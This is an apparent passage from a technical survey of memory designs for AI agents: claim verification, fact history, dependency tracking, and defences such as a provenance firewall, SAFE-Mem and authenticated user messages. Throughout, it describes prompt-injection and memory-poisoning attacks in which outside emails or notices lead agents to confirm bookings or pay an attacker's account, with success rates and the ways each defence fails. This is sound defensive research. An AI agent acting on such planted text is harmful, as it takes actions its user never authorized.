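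They also ran one of the few ablations that isolate the effect of source links. Both versions kept the full text, but one ignored the links and searched the whole conversation. Accuracy on LoCoMo was 83.6% without the links and 85.1% with them. On questions where the router went back to the original text, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.7%. So the links help the system find the right part of the original text, but most of the improvement over summaries comes from keeping that text.

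The last row of the table, on changed facts, is the most worrying for corrections. The router did no better than the summaries alone, while always reading the original text scored about 10 points higher. This may be because an outdated summary can look complete. "Free cancellation until the 12th" contains a specific date, so a router that checks for missing details would not open the conversation.

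Mem0, a widely used memory product, scored 68.4% on LoCoMo in the same study. Zhu and Wu's comparison lists it at 92.5% on the same benchmark, a figure from Mem0's own research. The versions and set-ups probably differ, but a 24-point gap for one product means that scores from different papers are a poor guide to which memory design is best.

### Checking a claim before storing it

A link to a source doesn't prevent a model from misreading the source. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, therefore check each claim before it enters memory. A model reads the claim and the relevant source text and rates how well the text supports the claim, from 0 to 1. It does this several times, and the system stores the claim only if the average is high enough:

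> store the claim if (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ 0.7

Here s₁ to s_K are the ratings, and K is normally five. The system doesn't compare separate answers and take a vote.

Zhang and Li tested this on two sets of real conversations, with 50 and 41 pairs of statements. One statement in each pair was correct and the other had one false detail, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. The check reduced the share of stored statements that were false from half to 34.1% in the first set and 36.7% in the second. It also rejected 42% of the correct statements in the first set, where the conversations often only implied the facts, and 7% in the second. On short synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the stored statements were false, but they treat this as an upper bound on the method's performance.

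The check had almost no effect on later answers in the real conversations, but this is weak evidence about its usefulness because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory. Five ratings took about a third of a second per claim. In the ablations, the researchers varied the number of ratings and the threshold but did not test the check without the source text.

More ratings didn't help much. On the synthetic texts, going from one to ten improved the share of correct stored statements by at most 1 or 2 points. This makes sense, because the ratings come from the same model reading the same text and are likely to share its mistakes. Suppose the model approves 90% of correct claims and 30% of false ones. One approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by three. For five approvals, there are two extreme cases:

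> if the approvals are independent: odds × 3⁵ = odds × 243
>
> if the model always repeats its first answer: odds × 3

Averaging reduces random variation between ratings but not an error that the model makes every time. It also can't correct a false source. If the source text is the assistant's reply about the 12th, the model could correctly give the invented deadline five high ratings. A call to the booking tool would expose the error.

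This kind of check could also block genuine corrections. In the tests on real conversations, the check compared new statements with a memory that already held the correct version, and the false ones differed from it in one detail. A user's correction has the same form. If the memory has a flight on the 14th and the traveller says it is on the 16th, the check might reject the new date as unsupported. The system would need to recognize that the traveller is the source of both dates and is entitled to replace the first.

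### Overwriting a correction or keeping its history

Once a system accepts the new flight date, it can overwrite the old one or mark it as no longer valid and link the new one to it. Mem0 overwrites or deletes, according to Zhu and Wu, who are describing a competitor. Graphiti keeps the old fact, marks when it stopped being valid and records which episode ended it. SurrealDB does this for updates from the same source, and says developers can query what the memory would have returned at an earlier time. If different sources disagree, it keeps both statements and stores the disagreement as an "uncertainty".

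The two approaches give the same answer to a simple question about the flight, but they differ on others.

| What someone needs later | If the system overwrote the 14th | If it closed the 14th and linked the 16th to it |
|---|---|---|
| The current flight date | the 16th | the 16th |
| Why the hotel booking starts on the 14th | no explanation in memory | the flight date was the 14th at the time |
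| To undo a mistaken correction | ask again or search the transcript | reopen the old date |
| To erase the old date for privacy | already gone from memory | the system must also erase the history |

Another drawback of keeping the history is that a search can return both an old fact and its replacement. In a case study of MemIR, the memory contained a plan for 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. The system found both, used the 4 pm claim as direct evidence and kept the 3 pm claim only as background. A model makes this choice each time someone asks a question, so it could choose wrongly.

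Graphiti records when a fact was true separately from when the system stored it, which helps distinguish a change in the facts from the correction of an error. Suppose a traveller's flight date is stored as the 14th and later replaced. If the airline moved the flight, the 14th was correct until the move. If the traveller mistyped the date, the 14th was never correct, and the only period to record is the time the system treated it as correct.

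Deleting a correction can leave the memory without a current value. Zep points out that a fact Graphiti has closed stays closed even after a deletion. If the traveller deleted the message with the new date, the 16th would lose its only source and disappear, but the 14th would stay closed, leaving no current flight date.

Both approaches also depend on the memory writer detecting that something has changed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Graphiti on simulated histories in which items such as software keys and datasets stopped being valid. In 56 of 240 cases, Graphiti stored no fact about the item that had failed. It closed only 90 of the 184 older facts that said a failed item had passed its checks. In another set of histories, Mem0 added the failure next to the old memory without replacing it.

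### Reopening conclusions that depended on an old fact

A correct update to one fact can still leave other memories out of date. Suppose the assistant had noted that the hotel dates fit the flight. The note was right when the flight was on the 14th, and the traveller's correction doesn't mention the hotel. A memory system that updates only the flight date would keep the note.

Wang and colleagues study this problem in agents that publish software and data. In one of their simulated histories, a library passes a security check. It depends on a model, which in turn depends on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory still says that the library passed, and nothing in that record mentions the key. The correct rule is:

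> an item passes = its own check holds AND every item it depends on passes

When the memory system Tether records a result, it also stores what the result depends on. The record for a library, for example, lists the exact versions it relies on. Before the agent reads the memory, a program follows these links through the entire store. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check it again. Doyle's truth maintenance system worked on the same principle, but Tether uses a language model to extract the reasons from conversation.

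The researchers tested it on 60 simulated histories, with GPT-6 Luna as both memory writer and agent. The second column shows how often the agent published an item after something it depended on had failed.

| Memory | Wrongly published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without dependency links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
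| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. The second row isolates the effect of the source records, because that memory uses the same retrieval and nearly the same writer instructions, and the agent sees the same fields. A cruder method, which reopened every earlier result after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. The links therefore reduce work mainly by showing which results a failure doesn't affect.

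The memory with links used 4.2 million tokens, 21% more than the memory without them. Graphiti used 23.4 million on the same histories. Tether also reopened 9.6% of the results that were still valid, because any newer version triggers a recheck.

The source records were more useful when a program acted on them than when the model had to interpret them. When the researchers gave the agent the records behind each result to reason about, instead of withdrawing the result, wrong publications rose from 0.3% to 2.6% and the agent read 55% more tokens.

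These results depend heavily on the memory writer recording the links. In the main test, users asked for the check and stated what the item depended on in the same message. In a smaller test, users sometimes stated the dependency in a separate session. The rate of wrong publications was 9.4% when that session came before the check and 22.1% when it came after. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing link. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the rate was 30% even in the main test, because the model missed both links and failures.

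The researchers also used 24 real security advisories for Go software. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether prevented every wrong publication of software that depended on the affected code, compared with a rate of 62% without links. When the user only mentioned an advisory in passing, with a range of version numbers, both memories usually failed to mark the affected versions, and the agent published about two-thirds of them. Wang and colleagues advise that the agent should still verify everything if links may be missing and even one wrong publication would be unacceptable.

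## Memory systems that limit what a stored statement can authorize

A source record can show that the request to confirm the non-refundable rate came from the hotel, but doesn't stop the assistant from sending the confirmation. To prevent that, the system also needs a rule about what the assistant may do with a hotel's statement, and a program that enforces the rule.

Three designs from the second half of 2026 limit what a stored statement can authorize. One checks the assistant's actions, another also controls which memories it may use in its answers, and the third protects the user's own words when a conversation is compacted. This section compares them using an example in which the assistant fetched the hotel's email with a tool and a model then stored the note "The user wants to confirm the non-refundable rate".

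### A gate between memory and actions

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which Xu and colleagues proposed in July 2026, would handle the note as follows:

1. The email tool returns the hotel's message. The platform records that the text came from outside and gives it the trust level "external".
2. A model condenses the message into the note, but it controls only the wording. The platform fills in separate fields for the source, the trust level and the history of changes, and the model can't edit them.
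3. The assistant later proposes a reply that accepts the rate. A program looks for the memories that support this call. If the call doesn't cite any by identifier, the program compares its arguments, such as the hotel's address or the booking number, with the identifiers stored alongside each memory.
4. The program classifies the reply as an action with outside effects, which requires a recorded confirmation from the user. The note has only "external" trust, so the program refuses the call or asks the traveller to confirm.

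The third step prevents the confirmation of one action from authorizing others. If the traveller confirmed a restaurant booking last week, that memory has a high trust level, but it doesn't match the hotel's address or booking number.

Xu and colleagues first measured how often ordinary memory writers misattribute outside text. They adapted tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools, and had six open-weight models condense outside text into memories without instructing them to track sources. In 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases, the memory presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. The agent then carried out the unauthorized action in 5% to 49% of cases, depending on which model had written the memory. Most of the misattributed memories did no immediate harm, but they stayed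 in the store. The models were fairly small and several generations old, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

The table shows the results with and without the gate when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories. The synthetic cases are ones the researchers wrote themselves.

| Set-up | Synthetic: attacks that succeeded | Synthetic: confirmed actions completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: confirmed actions completed |
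|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 93% | 100% | 49% | 4% |
| Gate, but no source fields in memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate and source fields | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros for attacks follow almost directly from the design. The researchers count an action as an attack only if the user never authorized it, and the gate refuses every high-risk action without a recorded confirmation. These zeros therefore mainly show that the program works as intended when all its labels are correct. The columns for confirmed actions are more informative, because a gate without source fields blocks everything. A gate can only prevent actions, so it can't explain the rise from 4% to 100% on the AgentDojo cases. The new memory records probably also gave the agent information it needed to complete the task.

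Simpler versions did worse. When the researchers asked the model to mention sources in the memory text but left out the gate, 97% of the attacks on the synthetic cases succeeded, compared with 87% for ordinary memories. Filtering the memories afterwards for signs of an outside source made no difference, because the summaries had already lost those signs. The researchers also tried inferring the source from a memory's wording. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let through 98% of attacks.

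The gate also depends on the search that retrieves memories. The researchers added 20 irrelevant memories to each of 726 cases taken from recorded agent runs. When the system retrieved ten memories, it blocked 21% of confirmed actions because the search had missed the confirmation. Retrieving twenty reduced this to 1%.

The firewall controls only tool calls, so the assistant could still say "you usually prefer non-refundable rates" when the traveller asks for advice about a room in Porto the following spring. If the traveller then agreed and confirmed the booking, the gate would allow it.

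### Labels that also limit answers

SAFE-Mem, designed by Li and colleagues, is also meant to prevent this type of error. It labels each claim by kind and authority, from description up to permission. The note about the non-refundable rate came from an outside email, so it counts only as a description. Each claim also has a scope, meaning the people its authority covers.

When the traveller asks a question, a model reads only the question and decides what kind of claim an answer needs and whom it concerns. A program then applies this rule:

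> The assistant may use a claim if both the claim's kind and its authority are at least as high as the kind the question needs. If the question needs more than a description, the claim's scope must also cover the person the question is about.

Answering "What did the hotel in Lisbon want?" requires only a description, so the assistant can use the note to report the hotel's request. Answering "Which rate should I book in Porto?" requires a preference of the traveller's own, so the program excludes the note before ranking memories by relevance. The note stays in memory, and the assistant can still use it to answer questions about the email.

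The program also checks tool calls for identifiers, such as booking codes, that aren't in the user's request. It looks for each one in the memories the assistant has just read and refuses the call if the identifier appears only in claims below the required level, which is never lower than an attribute.

Li and colleagues tested the design on MPBench, a collection of requests paired with web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs. They put all the cases into one user's memory. An attack succeeds if the answer adopts or acts on a planted claim rather than only reporting it. The table gives the lowest and highest results across four models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The middle column shows results for Louck's stricter design, which withholds every memory derived from outside text.

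| | No defense | Louck's stricter design | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 10.9–49.8% | 0.5–2.7% | 1.5–6.2% |
| Recall of what users asked it to keep | 71.5–79.5% | 2.0–9.6% | 83.1–86.3% |
| Didn't assert something a document only suggested about the user | 35.1–45.8% | 94.7–98.7% | 48.4–51.4% |
| Accuracy on LoCoMo | 39.5–50.4% | 39.5–50.4% | 47.0–61.3% |

SAFE-Mem blocks most attacks and also remembers more of what users asked it to keep. But in about half of the cases where a document suggested something about the user, the assistant still stated it as a fact, even though the rule should keep a document's claims out of such answers. These cases resemble the hotel example, where the email only makes a suggestion and nobody is attacking the traveller.

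SAFE-Mem's labels lower its accuracy on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, by about 4 points, so they don't explain its higher accuracy there. The system also stores passages in people's original words. When the researchers kept this storage but let every claim through, accuracy was 64.9% with GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 61.3% and 54.6% for the full design. The labels do provide the security, since 62% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o-mini when every claim was let through.

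The researchers also tried showing the assistant every claim with its level marked, instead of withholding the unsuitable ones. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini, while accuracy on LoCoMo improved by about 3 points. A weaker model apparently follows labels less reliably, so withholding unsuitable claims is safer.

The method depends on correctly identifying what a question needs. GPT-5.6-terra matched human judgments about whether a question needed more than a description 94% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini matched them 85% of the time. If the model wrongly decided that "Which rate should I book?" needs only a description, the hotel's request would become available as an answer. The opposite mistake would hide useful information. For example, if the model decided that "When do I check in?" asks for a fact about the traveller, the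 booking tool's answer would be hidden because it counts only as a description. On LongMemEval, SAFE-Mem raised overall accuracy from 45% to 58% but lowered it from 33% to 17% on questions about preferences, although there were only 30 of these.

Scope matters most when several people share a memory. In a test with simulated users of a medical database, one user planted misleading records, and the agent then wrote code that looked up the wrong patient for 72% of another user's questions. The check on tool calls stopped all of this code from running. Without scope, 44% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attacks, but it removed 71% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2%.

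### The cost of blocking by source

Louck's design blocks attacks about as well as SAFE-Mem, but it recalls less than 10% of what users explicitly asked it to keep. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such requests usually arrive together with outside text. If the traveller writes "remember that I need a ground-floor room" and attaches the hotel's email, a system that gives the whole input one label would withhold the traveller's request because of the email. SAFE-Mem avoids this by judging the traveller's sentences separately. A looser version of Louck's design, which restricts only security-relevant values, let 39% of attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini.

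In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found a similar drawback without any attackers. They gave models simulated company histories in which managers grant, change and withdraw permissions. One model kept a list of current permissions and updated it as messages arrived, and a second model decided on requests using only this list. The researchers added a filter that deleted any permission that cited a source not entitled to grant one.

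| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized requests carried out | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| Legitimate requests carried out | 93.1% | 53.2% |

The filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague because it took the minimum authority over all sources. Grouping the sources into sets that are each sufficient to grant the permission would keep these permissions, but the system would need to determine that the manager's message covers the purchase.

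The filter also missed some errors, because a permission can have the right source but the wrong content. Suppose the traveller writes "accept their offer if I can still cancel", and the memory keeps only "accept their offer". The source field would correctly name the traveller, so checking the source alone would not reveal the missing condition. Cerruti and colleagues had more success when they periodically rebuilt the list from the full history, though this uses up to three times as many input tokens.

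### Keeping the user's words through compaction

Some agents have a separate permission checker, which reads the user's request and lists the allowed actions before any tool runs. If the traveller asks to move the Lisbon reservation to the 16th, the list might contain that one change. In their November 2026 study of compaction, Fei and colleagues mainly tested Progent, a checker that takes the latest user message as the request.

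After compaction, that message is often written by a model. The researchers recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In all 1,108, the program put the summary in the place of the user's latest message. The researchers had set many of the sessions to compact early, but this probably doesn't affect where the summary goes. In the Lisbon example, the checker would treat "The user wants to confirm the non-refundable rate" as the traveller's own request and could allow the reply.

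A small experiment confirmed that the summary's position matters. The checker's list of permissions grew in 21 of 30 runs when the summary appeared in the user's place, and in none of 28 runs when it appeared as a tool result.

In the main test, a user gives the assistant a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice presents a different account number as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asks the assistant to pay this month's rent. The table shows how often the checker's permissions allowed a payment to the account in the notice.

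| Model that wrote the permissions | Based on the summary | Based on the user's own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 0% |

The summaries mentioned both account numbers, so the checker often allowed either one. When the notice contained an explicit order to pay, the summaries marked it as suspicious and the checker never allowed the payment, which fits the theorem on text-only judgments.

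An agent doesn't necessarily make every payment it is allowed to make. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4-mini acted as the agent and paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 sessions when the permissions came from the summary.

The researchers had also modified Progent to write new permissions for each request instead of once per session. A later summary couldn't change the original version's permissions. But in sessions with two tasks and no attack, the original version let the agent complete the second task in 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 for the modified one. A developer who wanted an agent to handle several requests would have good reason to make the same change.

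The remedy gives the assistant and the permission checker different inputs:

1. When a message from the traveller arrives, the harness calculates an authentication code with a secret key that the agent can't read:

   > code = MAC(key; session, message number, source, text)

Without the key, it is practically impossible to produce a valid message authentication code (MAC) for a new or altered message. At compaction, the harness copies all of the traveller's messages word for word, in order, and signs the complete list. A model may summarize everything else. At the next request, a program checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. It then passes the traveller's messages to the permission checker, while the assistant reads the summary. If any check fails, the assistant may not take any action.

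The codes keep out forged messages. The signed order stops anyone from reusing a genuine old message, and the count shows whether a later message, such as "don't confirm anything yet", is missing.

In the Lisbon example, the assistant might still read in the summary that the user wants the non-refundable rate and try to send the reply. The permission checker would receive only the traveller's messages, which don't mention accepting a rate, so it should block the reply.

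Fei and colleagues replayed 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions. When the summary was presented as a user message, without the remedy, the agent carried out 7 attacks and finished 9 of the user's tasks. With the remedy, and the summary presented as a tool result, it carried out no attacks and finished 19 tasks. But moving the summary to a tool result alone also stopped every attack, and the agent finished 18 tasks, so this test shows little benefit from authentication itself. The benefit is clearer in the rent test. When the checker read only the latest message, "pay this month's rent", it lacked the account number the user had given earlier, and in every session it allowed payment to any account.

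OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of this separation. Since 15 October 2026, the program that reviews Codex's actions has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues added a false user request to stored summaries. The earlier reviewer approved 5 of the 33 resulting actions, and the newer one approved none. The researchers also built a filter on the same principle, and it gave the checker the same text as the full remedy in all 40 replayed sessions. The authentication codes mattered only when the records passed through a file the agent could edit, because the filter then accepted old messages that someone had copied back in.

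### What happens when the labels are wrong

All three designs assume that the platform correctly records where each piece of text came from. In the original Lisbon conversation this is doubtful, because the traveller pasted the hotel's email into a message. The table compares what would happen if the platform recorded the whole message as the traveller's.

| Design | If a tool fetched the email | If the traveller pasted it and the platform didn't notice |
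|---|---|---|
| The firewall | The note can't support a reply | The note counts as user history, but a reply still needs a recorded confirmation |
| SAFE-Mem | The assistant can only report the request | The request can count as the traveller's own preference |
| Authenticated user messages | The request doesn't reach the permission checker | The request reaches the checker as the traveller's words |

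The firewall does best here because it doesn't accept even the user's genuine history as permission for a consequential action. Xu and colleagues tested something similar by relabelling 10% of sources as user history, which did not cause any attack to succeed. In one of their examples, Li and colleagues give every sentence on a pasted web page the authority of a description. That works only if the platform can identify which sentences the user pasted. Authenticating the traveller's messages doesn't help, because it certifies the pasted text too.

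Software can also mislabel text without the user doing anything unusual. Version 1.26.0 of smolagents, a library for building agents, gives tool results the user role by default and merges neighboring messages with the same role. When Fei and colleagues combined it with Progent, the permissions included the attacker's account in all 16 banking tasks they tried, and the agent completed 11 of the attacks.

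A trusted tool can also return a stranger's words. The booking system might return reliable dates along with a note that a travel agency typed into the reservation. Xu and colleagues' rule for such outputs works only if the platform knows what the tool read. Fei and colleagues let developers trust individual fields, so they could authenticate the check-in date but not the note. This is more precise, but someone has to decide who can write to each field of every tool. Li and colleagues avoid this work by treating all tool output as description.

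Missing labels cause a different problem from false ones. Xu and colleagues tested both on the 726 recorded cases:

| Change to the labels | Attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 9% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions labelled as harmless | 11% | 100% |

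When a label is missing, the firewall defaults to the most restrictive treatment, which blocks some legitimate actions but keeps the user protected. A false confirmation or risk label lets an attack through, and the share of successful attacks is close to the share of false labels. Missing labels are also easier to notice because users will complain about blocked actions, while a false label that permits an action causes no visible problem until the action turns out to be unwanted.

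Confirmations can solve many of these cases, provided that people read them. Xu and colleagues ran 250 cases to see how often the firewall asked unnecessary questions. It asked none in the 200 cases where the memory had enough authority, and one in each of the 50 where support was missing. These were separate short cases, and the researchers didn't measure how people respond after weeks of such questions. The protection depends on this:

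> P(unwanted action) = P(the agent proposes it) × P(the user approves it by mistake)

If an agent proposes an unwanted action in 49% of attacks, and its user approves one in five of these proposals without reading them, about 10% of attacks will still succeed. An attack is more likely to succeed if the agent asks "Confirm the rate?" than if it asks "The hotel's email asks you to accept a non-refundable rate. Do you want to?", which a system with source records could generate. Xu and colleagues don't claim to protect users who are tricked into a real confirmation. Li and colleagues' approach has the same limitation when an assistant suggests remembering a web page's recommendation and the user agrees.

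A user's genuine endorsement can also not have the intended effect. Suppose the traveller has read the fetched email and writes "yes, please do what they ask". The firewall would need a recorded confirmation for this particular reply. SAFE-Mem might block a reply that contains a rate code from memory, because the code appears only in a description and the traveller didn't repeat it. With authenticated messages, the permission checker would receive the traveller's sentence but not the email, so it couldn't determine what the hotel had asked for.

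Fei and colleagues tested a similar request, in which the user asked the assistant to pay the rent as the notice said. The checker worked from the user's own words and allowed the account in the notice in none of 80 sessions with GPT-4o and in 8 of 80 with GPT-5.5. Refusing was right in this test because the account was the attacker's. But the checker had no access to the notice, so it would probably refuse a genuine landlord's new account just as often.
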